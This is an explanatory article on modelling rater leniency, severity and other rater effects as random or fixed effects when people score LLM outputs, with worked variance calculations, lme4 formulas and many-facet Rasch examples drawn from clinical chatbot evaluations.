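# Modelling rater leniency and bias as random effects in human scoring of LLM outputs

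## How human scoring of model outputs works, and where raters differ

In human evaluation of large language models (LLMs), people read and score a model's outputs, usually because no automatic test can judge qualities such as clarity, completeness or tact. The scores depend on the rater as well as the text. Some raters give lower marks than their colleagues to the same texts, which psychometricians call severity, and others give higher marks, which they call leniency. A random-effects model treats these personal tendencies as draws from a distribution, so an analyst can estimate how widely raters vary and separate that variation from differences between the texts and from noise.

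### A typical evaluation

Researchers give a list of tasks to several models and save the outputs. An output is one model's response to one task, and raters score each output. For example, in *Evaluating search-enabled large language model interfaces for mpox public health consultation*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) chose 52 questions that members of the public might ask about mpox, submitted each one once to six chatbots, and saved 312 outputs. Two infectious-disease physicians and three nurses then independently scored every output, giving 1,560 scores on each criterion.

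A criterion is one dimension of quality, such as accuracy or empathy. Raters score each criterion using a rubric, a written description of what the points on the scale mean. On the accuracy scale of Zheng and colleagues, 1 means a completely inaccurate or misleading answer, 3 a partially accurate one, and 5 full agreement with medical guidelines. Raters normally practise before they begin. Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues (2026), in *Response drift across frontier large language models*, required raters to reach at least 80% agreement with expert ratings on practice items. For *DARC* (2026), a paper on aligning models when people disagree about what is good, annotators scored a shared set of examples and received feedback. Such calibration narrows differences in severity before the real scoring starts, so an analyst later finds only the leniency that remains after training.

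Evaluators also try to hide which model wrote what, so that a brand's reputation does not colour the score. Zheng and colleagues replaced the chatbots' names with codes and stripped out telltale formatting, though they concede that a rater might still recognise a system by its style. Blinding is far from universal. *Assessing the information quality of AI-generated patient educational materials for diabetes*, *Assessing the information quality of AI-generated patient educational materials for diabetes*

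, a review of 24 studies, counted only six that clearly reported hiding the source in full.

Shuffling the outputs is the other common precaution. Aledhari and colleagues balanced the order of presentation across participants, while Zheng and colleagues showed the six answers to each question together and did not formally randomise them. Having raters score alone also preserves the differences between them. In *Bilingual Performance of Large Language Models in Answering Consumer Health Questions*, two reviewers scored independently and then discussed discrepancies until they agreed. A consensus score does not show which reviewer was harsher, so anyone studying rater differences needs the scores from before the discussion.

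### The ways raters differ

Severity is the simplest rater effect. Eckes and Jin (2021) describe it as scoring consistently too low compared with a group of raters or with benchmark ratings. If five raters score a chatbot's summaries and one gives 3s where the others give 4s, that rater is severe relative to the panel. If all five give 4s to summaries with an expert benchmark rating of 3, the whole panel is lenient relative to the benchmark, and comparing the raters with one another won't reveal it.

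Centrality is a preference for the middle of the scale. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, give the example of a rater who uses only 3, 4 and 5 on a seven-point scale. If three answers deserve a 1, a 4 and a 7, and this rater gives them 3, 4 and 5, the average is right, but the gap between the best and worst answers shrinks from six points to two. The opposite habit, extremity, widens such gaps.

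Halo occurs when a rater's overall impression affects their scores on separate criteria. *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text* (Li and Chaturvedi, 2026) reproduces a case in which an LLM rater was asked to judge only the relevance of a summary about a football coach, but also complained that the text was disjointed, which is a matter of coherence. A human rater can make the same mistake, for instance by giving a correct answer a lower accuracy score because it is badly written.

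A rater's severity can also change over time. Wolfe, Moulder and Myford (2001), in *Detecting differential rater functioning over time (DRIFT)*, list practice and fatigue among the forms of this drift. For example, a rater scoring 312 outputs over two weeks might grow impatient and start giving 3s to answers that would have earned 4s earlier. If one model's outputs all come last, the whole drop falls on that model's scores, whereas shuffling the outputs spreads it across all the models. A score can also depend on the text rated just before. *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings* distinguishes contrast, where a mediocre text looks better after a poor one, from assimilation, where the poor text lowers the score of the next.

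Myford and Wolfe (2003), in *Detecting and measuring rater effects using many-facet Rasch measurement*, add randomness (inconsistent scoring) and differential severity to the list. A rater who is especially harsh on one model, for example, shows differential severity in the form of a rater-by-model interaction.

### Same ranking, different level

Two raters can agree perfectly about which outputs are better and still differ in leniency. Take five answers, scored from 1 to 5:

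| Output | Rater A | Rater B |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 |

Rater A averages 3.4 and Rater B 2.4. Computing a correlation involves subtracting each rater's average from their scores, which leaves both raters with −1.4, −0.4, −0.4, 0.6 and 1.6. The correlation is therefore 1, although the raters never gave the same score to the same answer. A team that releases only answers scoring 4 or more would release two using A's scores and one using B's.

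A correlation between two raters' scores subtracts each rater's average, so it cannot show whether one is more lenient. Raters with equal averages may still rank the outputs in opposite orders. Winsteps' *Rater misbehavior*, a help page for software that analyses ratings, separates whether raters give identical scores, whether they agree on which performances are better, and whether they are equally lenient. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) notes that automated graders that correlate equally well with a criterion can still differ in severity.

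Whether it matters that one rater scores higher than another depends on how the scores are used. *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation from the Stanford AIMS Lab, describes one judge who gives 4s and 5s where another gives 2s and 3s, though their rankings are identical. This difference undermines claims about a model's absolute quality, but it doesn't change the order of the models when both judges score all of them.

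### The basic equation

For a single criterion, the simplest useful model of a score is a sum:

**score = mean + model effect + output effect + rater intercept + residual**

The mean is the average score over all models, outputs and raters. The model effect is how far one model's average lies above or below that mean. The output effect is how far one response scores above or below its model's average with all raters because it is better or worse. The rater intercept is how far one rater's scores lie above or below the average rater's, all else equal, so it is positive for a lenient rater and negative for a severe one. The residual is the part of a score that these terms don't account for.

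Suppose the mean score is 3.5. A model scores 0.3 above the mean on average, one of its answers is 0.6 worse than its usual standard, and the rater scores 0.4 lower than the average rater. The first four terms add up to 2.8. The rater must give a whole number and chooses 3, so the residual is 0.2. The residual includes this rounding, along with lapses of attention and the rater's particular liking for this answer. If each rater scores each output only once, an analyst cannot distinguish that liking from momentary variation in the rater's judgment.

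When two raters score the same output, the mean, the model effect and the output effect are the same for both. Subtracting one score from the other cancels those terms and leaves the difference between the raters' intercepts plus the difference between their residuals. Over many shared outputs, the residual differences tend to average out while the intercept difference stays constant, so analysts can tell leniency from noise.

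If the effects are independent, the variance of the scores within one model is the sum of the output variance, the variance of the rater intercepts (the rater variance) and the residual variance. The intraclass correlation is the share of this total that comes from real differences between outputs. In the example of Raters A and B, the output variance is 1.3, the rater variance is 0.5 and the residual variance is zero, so the intraclass correlation is 1.3/1.8, or 0.72. Some versions of the index leave the rater variance out of the total, which would raise the result to 1, so a reader interested in leniency has to check which version a paper reports. *Large language models show high clinical safety but differences in completeness* (Vossen, Baraliakos and Polyzou, 2026) used such a "consistency" version for ten rheumatologists scoring four chatbots.

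Published equations split a score into different terms. Aledhari and colleagues replace the basic equation's output term with a question term, since a hard question tends to lower every model's score. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, study one agent over time. They write a score as the agent's current reliability plus the rater's severity plus noise, and they count the difficulty of the individual session as noise.

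A single intercept per rater captures severity but none of the other rater effects in the catalogue. For example, the central rater described earlier, who turned 1, 4 and 7 into 3, 4 and 5, has an intercept of zero, so the intercept misses this narrowing of the scores. The intercept is also constant, whereas *Cognitive Diagnostic Models for Rater Effects* points out that a real rater's severity is likely to fluctuate.

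### Fixed and random effects

An analyst can treat the rater intercepts in either of two ways.

| | Raters as fixed effects | Raters as random effects |
|---|---|---|
| Each intercept is | a separate unknown constant | a draw from a distribution centred on zero |
| The analyst estimates | one number per rater | the variance of the distribution |
| Conclusions concern | these particular raters | the population the raters come from |

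Whether to treat raters as fixed or random effects depends on the purpose of the analysis, not on the raters themselves. Fixed effects suit a hospital that always uses the same five clinicians and wants to know how harsh each of them is, while random effects are better if the five represent any clinicians who might have done the scoring. Aledhari and colleagues treated their 47 participants as random effects and the ten models as fixed, since they wanted to compare only those ten models. Vossen and colleagues treated their ten rheumatologists as fixed effects.

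Treating rater intercepts as random effects also requires the analyst to specify which population the raters represent, and the usual model assumes that the intercepts follow a normal distribution.

### Crossed and nested designs

The equation can separate raters from outputs only if the right people score the right things. In a crossed design every rater scores every output. In a nested design each group of raters has outputs of its own. Many evaluations fall in between, with partial overlap. Here is how four raters might share four outputs:

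| Output | Crossed | Nested | Partial overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana, Ben, Cleo, Dan | Ana, Ben | Ana, Ben |
| 2 | Ana, Ben, Cleo, Dan | Ana, Ben | Ben, Cleo |
| 3 | Ana, Ben, Cleo, Dan | Cleo, Dan | Cleo, Dan |
| 4 | Ana, Ben, Cleo, Dan | Cleo, Dan | Dan, Ana |

If outputs 3 and 4 score a point lower than outputs 1 and 2 in the nested design, they may be worse, or Cleo and Dan may be severe. The equation predicts the same scores if Cleo's and Dan's intercepts are lowered by a point and the effects of outputs 3 and 4 are raised by a point. The data still allow a comparison of Cleo with Dan, but not of Cleo with Ana. The same problem arises when groups split the criteria, for example when physicians score only accuracy and patients score only clarity.

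Partial overlap links raters in a chain, as when Ana shares an output with Ben, Ben with Cleo, and Cleo with Dan. In *Evaluating chain-of-thought prompting in a GPT chatbot for BCID2 interpretation and stewardship*, two of four physicians reviewed each case. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish warn that collecting several ratings per output is not enough if some raters never share outputs with the rest. Zhang and Esposito add that which rater gets a session must not depend on its difficulty, because a rater who gets the hard cases will look severe.

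A published design described as "crossed" may not cross raters with outputs. Aledhari and colleagues call their design fully crossed, and every participant did score every combination of question and model. But each participant had personally collected the responses, so raters were not crossed with outputs, and two people scoring the same combination could have read different texts.

### Where the methods come from

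Both main traditions were developed for scoring people. Lee Cronbach, N. Rajaratnam and Goldine Gleser introduced generalizability theory in 1963. It treats raters, tasks and occasions as "facets", each a possible source of variation, and estimates how much of the variance in scores comes from each. The basic equation above, with random raters, follows this tradition. John Michael Linacre introduced many-facet Rasch measurement in 1989. It extends a model published by the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch in 1960, and gives each rater a severity parameter on a scale of log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of one score category against the one below). Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)* describes raters in this model as independent experts, not "scoring machines".

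Analysts disagree about what differences between raters represent. Some treat them as sampling variation, because the panel is one draw from a larger pool of raters and another panel would have produced somewhat different scores. Others treat them as error that an analyst should measure for each rater and remove from the scores. A third view is that they show how people with different standards judge the same output, and that an evaluation should keep this information.

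## The case for treating raters as a random sample

People who read an evaluation of a chatbot rarely care about the individuals who scored it. If three rheumatologists give high marks to a model's consent forms, doctors at a hospital in another city want to know whether their own rheumatologists would do the same. The three raters stand in for everyone else who might have done the scoring. The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter treats a test's items, judges and occasions as a sample from a larger "universe". On this view, a score is worth relying on only if a different sample would have produced much the same one.

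If raters are a random sample from a larger population, any one rater's leniency matters less than how much leniency varies between raters, because this variance determines how much the result would change with a different panel. When the variance is small, any rater from the same population would have given roughly the same scores, so a team can treat its panel's average as the view of such raters in general. When it is large, the average partly reflects which raters happened to be available. Collecting more outputs doesn't fix this, since each rater applies the same leniency to all of them.

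### Telling leniency from noise

Suppose raters A, B and C each score the same four outputs from one model on a five-point scale.

| Output | A | B | C | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4.67 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3.33 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2.33 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.67 |
| Average | 4.0 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 |

With only one model, there is no model effect to estimate, and each score is the mean plus an output effect, a rater intercept and a residual.

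Output 1 alone is little help in estimating leniency. C gave it a 4 and the others gave it a 5, but C may be severe or may have misread a sentence. The variance of the three scores, 0.333, estimates the sum of the rater variance and the residual variance, and one output isn't enough to separate them. Each of the other outputs has the same problem when taken alone, and the same variance of 0.333.

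The four outputs together make it possible to separate leniency from noise, because a rater's intercept stays the same from one output to the next and noise does not. C scores every output exactly one point below A. Independent lapses of attention would rarely produce such a constant gap, so most of it is probably a standing difference in leniency. B agrees with A on outputs 1 and 4 and with C on outputs 2 and 3, which is evidence of noise.

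Covariance, which measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together, gives an estimate of the rater variance. The covariance between the three raters' scores on one output and their scores on another is positive if the same raters tend to score high on both. Residuals on different outputs are independent, so on average only the rater intercepts contribute to the covariance. The four outputs form six pairs, and the average covariance over those pairs, 0.222, is the estimated rater variance. The remaining 0.111 of the 0.333 is residual variance.

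### From mean squares to variances

The usual textbook method for getting the same numbers is analysis of variance, which starts from mean squares. A mean square is a sum of squared deviations divided by its degrees of freedom, the number of those deviations that can vary independently.

The raters' averages of 4.0, 3.5 and 3.0 deviate from the overall mean of 3.5 by 0.5, 0 and −0.5. The squares of these deviations add up to 0.5. Each average comes from four scores, so the sum of squares is 4 × 0.5 = 2.0. Three deviations from their own mean have two degrees of freedom, so the mean square is 2.0 / 2 = 1.0.

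The outputs' deviations are 1.167, −0.167, −1.167 and 0.167. Their squares add up to 2.778. Multiplying by the number of raters, three, gives 8.333, and dividing by the three degrees of freedom gives 2.778 again.

Each score's residual is the score minus the overall mean and both deviations. B gave output 1 a 5, and the mean and deviations add up to 3.5 + 0 + 1.167 = 4.667, so the residual is 0.333. The squares of all twelve residuals add up to 0.667. Dividing by the (3 − 1) × (4 − 1) = 6 degrees of freedom gives a residual mean square of 0.111.

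The rater mean square reflects noise as well as differences in leniency. Even three equally lenient raters would have slightly different averages. The AIMS chapter describes the same problem in estimates of models' ability, where noisy estimates vary more than the true values, and corrects for it by subtracting the variance that noise alone would produce. Here, the three rater averages have a variance of 0.25, and residual noise in an average of four scores has a variance of 0.111/4, or 0.028. Subtracting it leaves an estimated leniency variance of 0.222.

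Expected mean squares express the same correction for every source of variation at once. They are the values that each mean square would take on average over many repetitions of the study:

| Source | Mean square | Expected value | Estimated variance |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Raters | 1.000 | residual variance + 4 × rater variance | (1.000 − 0.111)/4 = 0.222 |
| Outputs | 2.778 | residual variance + 3 × output variance | (2.778 − 0.111)/3 = 0.889 |
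| Residual | 0.111 | residual variance | 0.111 |

The multiplier 4 is the number of outputs in each rater's average, and 3 is the number of raters in each output's average. The analyst sets each observed mean square equal to its expected value and solves for the variances. The output variance doesn't appear in the raters' row because all three raters scored the same four outputs, so a very good answer raises all their averages equally and doesn't change the differences between them.

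A rater variance of 0.222 corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.47. If intercepts follow a normal distribution, about two-thirds of raters in the population score within half a point of the average rater.

### What a small rater variance permits

A team can use these variances to predict how another panel would have scored the outputs, which it can't do by analysing raters A, B and C as individuals. Averaging over several raters divides both the rater variance and the residual variance by the number of raters. Averaging over outputs as well further divides the residual variance by the number of outputs, but doesn't reduce the rater variance any further.

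If two separate panels of three raters scored the four outputs above, their overall averages would typically differ by about 0.4 points (one standard deviation of the difference). Having both panels score 400 outputs of the same kind would only reduce this to 0.39, whereas enlarging each panel to twelve raters and keeping the original four outputs would halve it to 0.2. If the rater variance were 0.01, two panels of three scoring 400 outputs would differ by less than 0.1, so the choice of panel would hardly matter.

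The intraclass correlation summarises the same information as a proportion. The version for agreement counts leniency as error:

**0.889 / (0.889 + 0.222 + 0.111) = 0.73**

The version for consistency leaves leniency out:

**0.889 / (0.889 + 0.111) = 0.89**

Both figures describe the score of one rater. Averaging all three raters divides the error terms by three, which raises agreement to 0.89 and consistency to 0.96. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) gives a larger example, with simulated scores from three human raters for 120 written requests by learners of English. The variances are 0.871 for the responses, 0.145 for the raters and 0.391 for the residual. Consistency is then 0.69 for one rater and 0.87 for the average of three. With the same variances, agreement would be 0.62 and 0.83. Most of the error here is residual noise, so making the raters equally lenient would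 improve the scores less than reducing their inconsistency.

Researchers often report the intraclass correlation for the average of several raters' scores, which is higher than the one for a single rater. Şahin, Gürler Balta and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Support Tool for Preoperative Patient Education in Anesthesiology*, had five professors score the answers of five chatbots and obtained an agreement of 0.819 for overall quality, which they call good. This is the reliability of the five professors' average score, and it implies a reliability of about 0.48 for a single professor's score.

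In most rating studies, a high intraclass correlation means that raters agree, but it can also mean that they differ a lot in leniency. *Constraints are all you need*, in which 65 people rated web pages designed by AI, uses the term for the share of variance that comes from the raters, which was 0.50 (a rater variance of 0.340 and a residual variance of 0.342).

### Leaving out the output effect

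Estimating the rater variance correctly requires an effect for the outputs too, even if nobody is interested in individual outputs. Suppose an analyst fits only a mean, a rater intercept and a residual to the twelve scores above. The rater mean square is still 1.0. But the differences between good and bad outputs now count as residual variation. The residual sum of squares becomes 8.333 + 0.667 = 9.0, with 3 + 6 = 9 degrees of freedom, so the estimated residual variance is 1.0. The estimated rater variance is then

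**(1.0 − 1.0) / 4 = 0**

The analyst would report that raters do not differ in leniency, even though the raters haven't changed and C still scores every output a point below A.

The reduced model wrongly treats each rater's four scores as independent draws with a variance of 1.0, as if one rater might by chance have received better outputs than another. If so, the averages of equally lenient raters would have a variance of 1.0/4 = 0.25. This is exactly the variance of the three averages, so the model can attribute their differences to chance. But all three raters scored the same outputs, so chance in the selection of outputs can't explain why their averages differ.

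The result generalises to any crossed design in which every rater scores every output once. The enlarged residual mean square is an average of the old output and residual mean squares, weighted by their degrees of freedom. With R raters, the outputs account for one part in R of those degrees of freedom, and their expected mean square contains R times the output variance. The two factors cancel, so the expected value of the enlarged residual is the residual variance plus the output variance. For n outputs, the expected estimate of the rater variance is therefore

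**[(residual variance + n × rater variance) − (residual variance + output variance)] / n = rater variance − output variance / n**

In the example this is 0.222 − 0.889/4, which is zero. A larger output variance would make the result negative. Because a variance cannot be negative, most software would then report a boundary estimate of zero.

The omission matters less as the number of outputs grows. With an output variance of 0.889, it lowers the expected rater variance by 0.222 for 4 outputs, by 0.044 for 20 and by 0.009 for 100. This can hide rater leniency completely in a pilot study with a handful of outputs, but it has little effect in a large evaluation. In a fully nested design, where each rater has separate outputs, the omission causes no such bias, because chance differences between the raters' outputs do affect their averages. If each output in that design has only one score, an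 analyst can't estimate the output variance separately anyway.

Şahin and colleagues provide a partial case. They put 30 questions to the five chatbots, and five professors scored all 150 answers. Their model includes intercepts for the question and the evaluator, but none for the individual answer. The question intercept accounts for a hard question that lowers every chatbot's score, but not for one chatbot's unusually poor answer, which all five professors would mark down. Omitting the answer intercept has a negligible effect on the estimated rater variance because each professor scored 150 answers. Even if the answer-specific effects had a variance of 1.5, the omission would lower the estimate by only about 0.01.

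The comparison between chatbots is more vulnerable because, without an intercept for the answer, the model treats five scores of one bad answer as five independent pieces of evidence against the chatbot that wrote it. If the answer-specific variance were as large as the residual variance, the standard errors for differences between chatbots would be a little over half their proper size. Şahin and colleagues found that ChatGPT scored higher overall than each of the other four, with adjusted p-values from below 0.001 to 0.029. The weakest of those differences might not remain significant if the model included an intercept for the answer.

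### Unbalanced data and restricted maximum likelihood

Solving mean squares works neatly when every rater scores every output, but real panels have missing scores. If C had never scored output 3, the weakest of the four, C's average would rise from 3.0 to 3.33, and the difference between A's and C's averages would shrink from 1 point to 0.67. C would look less severe only because C missed the worst output. On the three outputs that both scored, their averages would still differ by 1 point. When scores are missing, analysts can also compute the sums of squares in several ways, which lead to different variances.

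Most analysts therefore use likelihood. The likelihood of a set of variances is the probability (strictly, the probability density) of the observed scores if those variances were the true ones. Software searches for the output, rater and residual variances with the highest likelihood. This method can use whatever scores exist, and it compares C with A mainly through the outputs both scored.

Ordinary maximum likelihood tends to underestimate variances because it treats the estimated mean as though it were the true mean. The estimated mean is calculated from the same data, so the squared deviations from it are too small. For a simple variance, the usual correction is to divide by one less than the number of observations. For example, the squared deviations of the three rater averages add up to 0.5. Dividing by three gives 0.167, a third less than the 0.25 that comes from dividing by two. Restricted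 maximum likelihood (REML) extends this correction to more complicated models. It uses combinations of scores that don't depend on the mean or any other fixed effects, and finds the variances that make those combinations most probable.

In a balanced design, REML gives the same variance estimates as the mean squares unless one of the mean-square estimates is negative. Kishore found that the two methods agreed to three decimal places on 7,200 simulated ratings by language models, and that deleting 3% of the ratings at random changed no variance estimate by more than 0.001. REML can still give wrong estimates if raters skip outputs for reasons related to the scores they would have given.

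A widely used program for such models is lme4, a package for the statistical language R. It uses REML by default. For the worked example, the formula is:

```
lmer(score ~ 1 + (1 | output) + (1 | rater), data = ratings)
```

The first `1` is the overall mean. Each bracketed term gives every output, or every rater, its own intercept, drawn from a distribution whose variance lme4 estimates. Deleting `(1 | output)` produces the mistaken estimate of zero described above, and lme4 warns of a "singular" fit when it estimates a variance as zero. The same warning appears whether the raters really are alike or the model lacks an output effect.

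For an evaluation that gives the same tasks to several models, a suitable formula is:

```
lmer(score ~ model + (1 | task) + (1 | output) + (1 | rater), data = ratings)
```

Here `model` is a fixed effect, and `task` accounts for questions that are hard for every model. Each output needs its own label. If the analyst numbers outputs from 1 to 50 separately for each model, lme4 will treat output 7 from every model as the same text.

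*Process-Oriented, Behaviorally Anchored Assessment of Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Agha, Jalil and colleagues, 2026) sets out formulas of this kind in advance for a study of how models and medical students reason about urgent cases. Two examiners will score every answer, and an intercept for each answer keeps the analysis from treating the two scores as independent. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* uses a simpler version for expert scores of simulated counselling sessions, with an intercept for each evaluator and another for each transcript. Its fixed effects are the counselling system and the client's age group and sex.

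### Shrinkage

The random-effects model also gives an estimate for each individual rater. A's average is 0.5 above the overall mean, but part of that is probably luck, since noise helps to determine which rater ends up at the top. The model therefore shrinks the raw figure towards zero. In a crossed design, the shrunken intercept is the raw deviation multiplied by

**rater variance / (rater variance + residual variance / number of outputs)**

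In the example, the factor is 0.222/(0.222 + 0.028) = 0.889, so A's +0.5 becomes +0.44, C's −0.5 becomes −0.44, and B stays at zero. The output variance and the intraclass correlation for consistency also happen to be 0.889 for these scores.

The factor rises with the number of outputs a rater has scored and falls as scoring gets noisier. With the same variances, the estimate would keep two-thirds of the raw deviation for a rater who had scored only one output, and 99% for one who had scored 40. If the residual variance were 1.0, it would keep only 47% for a rater who had scored four outputs.

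Shrinkage follows from treating raters as a sample. Someone who knows that raters generally differ by about half a point should doubt that a new rater is really two points harsh on the evidence of three outputs. But shrinkage also pulls the estimate for a rater who really is that harsh towards the average. Any error in the estimated rater variance also affects the shrunken values. When that estimate is zero, as it was without the output effect, the factor is also zero, and the model assigns A and C the same leniency despite the constant one-point gap between them.

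### Two clinical comparisons

Several medical studies published in 2026 fitted rater intercepts when comparing texts by language models with texts by physicians. Xie, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Quality, readability, and information fidelity*, used the records of 70 patients who had received targeted therapy for rheumatic and related diseases at a Beijing hospital. They compared the consent text a physician had written for each patient with one that the model DeepSeek-V4-pro generated from the same case data. Three rheumatologists trained together on practice texts and then scored all 140 texts on 13 items. They saw the texts one at a time in random order, without knowing whether a physician or the model had written them.

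In lme4 notation, their model was:

```
score ~ source + (1 | case) + (1 | text) + (1 | rater)
```

The intercept for the text is the output effect, and the intercept for the case allows for patients whose circumstances make any consent form harder to write. The model's texts scored 9.95 points higher than the physicians' (95% confidence interval 9.36 to 10.54), mainly because they covered risks, benefits and alternatives more fully. The median total was 60 for the model's texts and 50 for the physicians'. When other physicians checked the texts against the records, they found unsupported statements about the patient in 27% of the model's texts and in none of the physicians'.

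Agreement among the rheumatologists varied widely by item. The intraclass correlation for the average of their three scores ranged from 0.53 to 0.98. The lowest value would be about 0.27 for a single rater.

*Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Counseling for Continuous Glucose Monitoring in Diabetes* (Guo, Lai and colleagues, 2026) used a partially crossed panel of six senior diabetes clinicians in the UK. Each clinician wrote answers to 24 patient questions, and a system built on GPT-5.1 answered the same questions. The clinicians then rated all 288 answers on six criteria, with three raters per answer and nobody rating their own. The main model had intercepts for the patient case and the rater, with the rater intercept included to allow for each clinician's scoring tendencies. The system's answers scored 0.782 points higher than the clinicians' on a five-point scale (95% confidence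 interval 0.692 to 0.872).

This model has no intercept for the individual answer, so its confidence interval may be somewhat too narrow. Guo and colleagues avoided this problem in a second analysis, which averaged the three scores for each answer and compared the averages in pairs. The median difference was 0.82, so the advantage over the clinicians' answers doesn't depend on leaving out the intercept. It is less certain how far the advantage reflects quality, because raters who guessed an answer's source were right 87.5% of the time.

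Agreement figures can be misleading when they combine sources. In this study, the intraclass correlation for a single rater was 0.272 across all 288 answers, but only 0.154 among the system's answers and 0.045 among the clinicians' answers. The combined figure is higher because it counts the gap between the two sources as part of the variation between outputs. The raters agreed more about which source was stronger than about which of two answers from the same source was stronger.

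Neither article reports the estimated rater variance. Both include a rater intercept to adjust for differences in leniency but present only the difference between sources. If the raters stand in for other raters, readers need the rater variance to judge whether another panel would also have given the Beijing texts a median of 60. *Constraints are all you need* does report it, and there the rater variance was about as large as the residual variance.

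### Panels chosen for convenience

A critic can fairly object that evaluators don't draw their panels at random from a register of clinicians. They recruit colleagues and whoever else has the time. Guo and colleagues recruited senior specialists from large hospital trusts, and Şahin and colleagues recruited five professors. The critic would conclude that a variance estimated from such raters describes no definable population.

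The random-effects model requires only that the raters be exchangeable, not that they be drawn at random. Raters are exchangeable if, before seeing any scores, the analyst has no reason to expect one to be more lenient than another. That is often a reasonable judgment about a convenience panel. When it isn't, the analyst can add a term for the expected difference. For example, the two physicians and three nurses who scored chatbots' answers about mpox might differ by profession. A fixed effect for profession would account for that difference, and the random intercepts would then describe the variation within each profession.

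Raters can be exchangeable, however, without representing clinicians at large. Colleagues who trained together and read the same guidelines probably score more alike than clinicians in general, and training for the study makes their scores even more similar. In the study by Agha and colleagues, examiners must reach an intraclass correlation above 0.85 on practice cases before they score any study data, and they are recalibrated immediately if agreement later falls below 0.75. Any rater variance the study finds will be the variance among examiners who have met this standard. A small variance would support averaging over more examiners recruited and trained in the same way, but it would be weak evidence of how untrained doctors would score the same answers.

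Another response is to treat the raters as fixed and give up the claim about other raters. *Benchmarking Generative AI Chatbots in Preventive Medicine* does this, using a mixed-effects intraclass correlation because its two investigators were the specific raters of interest. *Automating evaluation of LLM-generated responses to patient questions about rare diseases* instead treats its three physicians as a random sample from a larger population of raters. For absolute agreement, the two approaches use the same formula and would give the same number from the same scores, but only the random-sample approach lets that number be generalized to other similar raters.

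Treating raters as random rather than fixed changes the reliability estimate when an analyst can separate each rater's preferences for particular responses from noise. In Kishore's main example, three language models each score every response several times. The reliability of their combined ranking is 0.93 with the models as a random sample and 0.98 with them as fixed. The fixed estimate is higher because it counts the models' individual preferences for particular responses as part of what the panel is measuring. Kishore accepts the higher figure only for claims about that panel of models.

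Researchers don't always choose between fixed and random effects consistently. Agha and colleagues treat the five cases in the first phase of their study as fixed because they chose them deliberately and don't regard them as a sample from a larger pool. They also chose their three examiners deliberately, but give them random intercepts. This is defensible if they want their conclusions to extend to other trained examiners but not to other cases, though they don't give that reason.

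The objection narrows the population that a rater variance describes, and authors should say which population they mean. It is a weaker reason for treating raters as fixed, because authors usually draw conclusions that go beyond their own panel. For example, Guo and colleagues conclude from the ratings of six specialists that a system like theirs can write answers that specialists in general judge favourably.

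## The case for measuring and correcting each rater's severity

Suppose two chatbots write equally good answers, but a hospital's harshest reviewer scores most of the first chatbot's answers and its most generous reviewer scores most of the second's. The second chatbot will get a higher average score. To adjust the two reviewers' scores, the hospital needs to know how harsh each of them is, not just that reviewers in general differ by about half a point.

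On this view, raters are particular people, severity is a familiar kind of error, and a score means little until it is adjusted for the rater's severity. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) applies this argument to leaderboards. Including a severity term for each judge keeps one model from outranking another only because its judge was more lenient.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish think the need to measure and correct rater severity is greater in AI than in school testing. Testing companies employ large pools of trained career raters, and some research has found no large rater effects among them. AI developers often hire small temporary panels through crowdsourcing sites or annotation companies, and a few unusual raters can shift a small panel's results. In an early version of the project described in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019),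 OpenAI asked for ratings from 1 to 10 and had to normalise them, because two good labelers often ranked texts in roughly the same order but used the numbers differently.

### The many-facet Rasch model

The standard tool for this correction is the many-facet Rasch model. For each step up the scale, it describes the odds that a rater gives the higher of two neighbouring scores:

**log(odds of k over k − 1) = output quality − criterion difficulty − rater severity − threshold k**

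All four terms are in logits, the units of log-odds. Severity has the opposite sign to the rater intercept used so far, so a positive severity means a harsh rater.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---:|
| Output quality | how good the output is, whoever scores it | 1.5 |
| Criterion difficulty | how hard it is to score well on this criterion | 0.2 |
| Rater severity | how harsh the rater is | 0 or 1 |
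| Threshold for a 4 | how hard the step from 3 to 4 is on this scale | 0.3 |

For a rater of average severity (zero), the log-odds of a 4 over a 3 are 1.5 − 0.2 − 0 − 0.3 = 1.0, so this rater is 2.7 times as likely to give the output a 4 as a 3 (e to the power of 1.0 is 2.7). Each additional logit of severity divides the odds of any score over the one below it by 2.7. For a harsh rater with a severity of 1, the log-odds are therefore zero, and a 3 and a 4 are equally likely.

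How many points a rater's harshness takes off depends on the output. If the thresholds for scores of 2, 3, 4 and 5 are −1.5, −0.5, 0.3 and 1.7, the average rater's expected score for this output is 4.08 and the harsh rater's is 3.32, a gap of 0.76. For an outstanding output with a quality of 4.2, the expected scores are closer, at 4.90 and 4.76, because even the harsh rater gives it mostly 5s. A linear model with one intercept per rater would subtract the same number of points in both cases.

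Only differences between the terms affect the odds. Adding 1 to every output's quality and every rater's severity changes no prediction, so the analyst has to choose a zero point. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, set it by centring each set of terms on its own mean. They fitted the model to three experts' and five crowd workers' scores for 1,600 news summaries on four criteria. Even with severity in the model, individual scores typically differed from the model's expected value by 0.89 points on a five-point scale. Correcting for severity may therefore leave most of the disagreement between two raters about a given summary.

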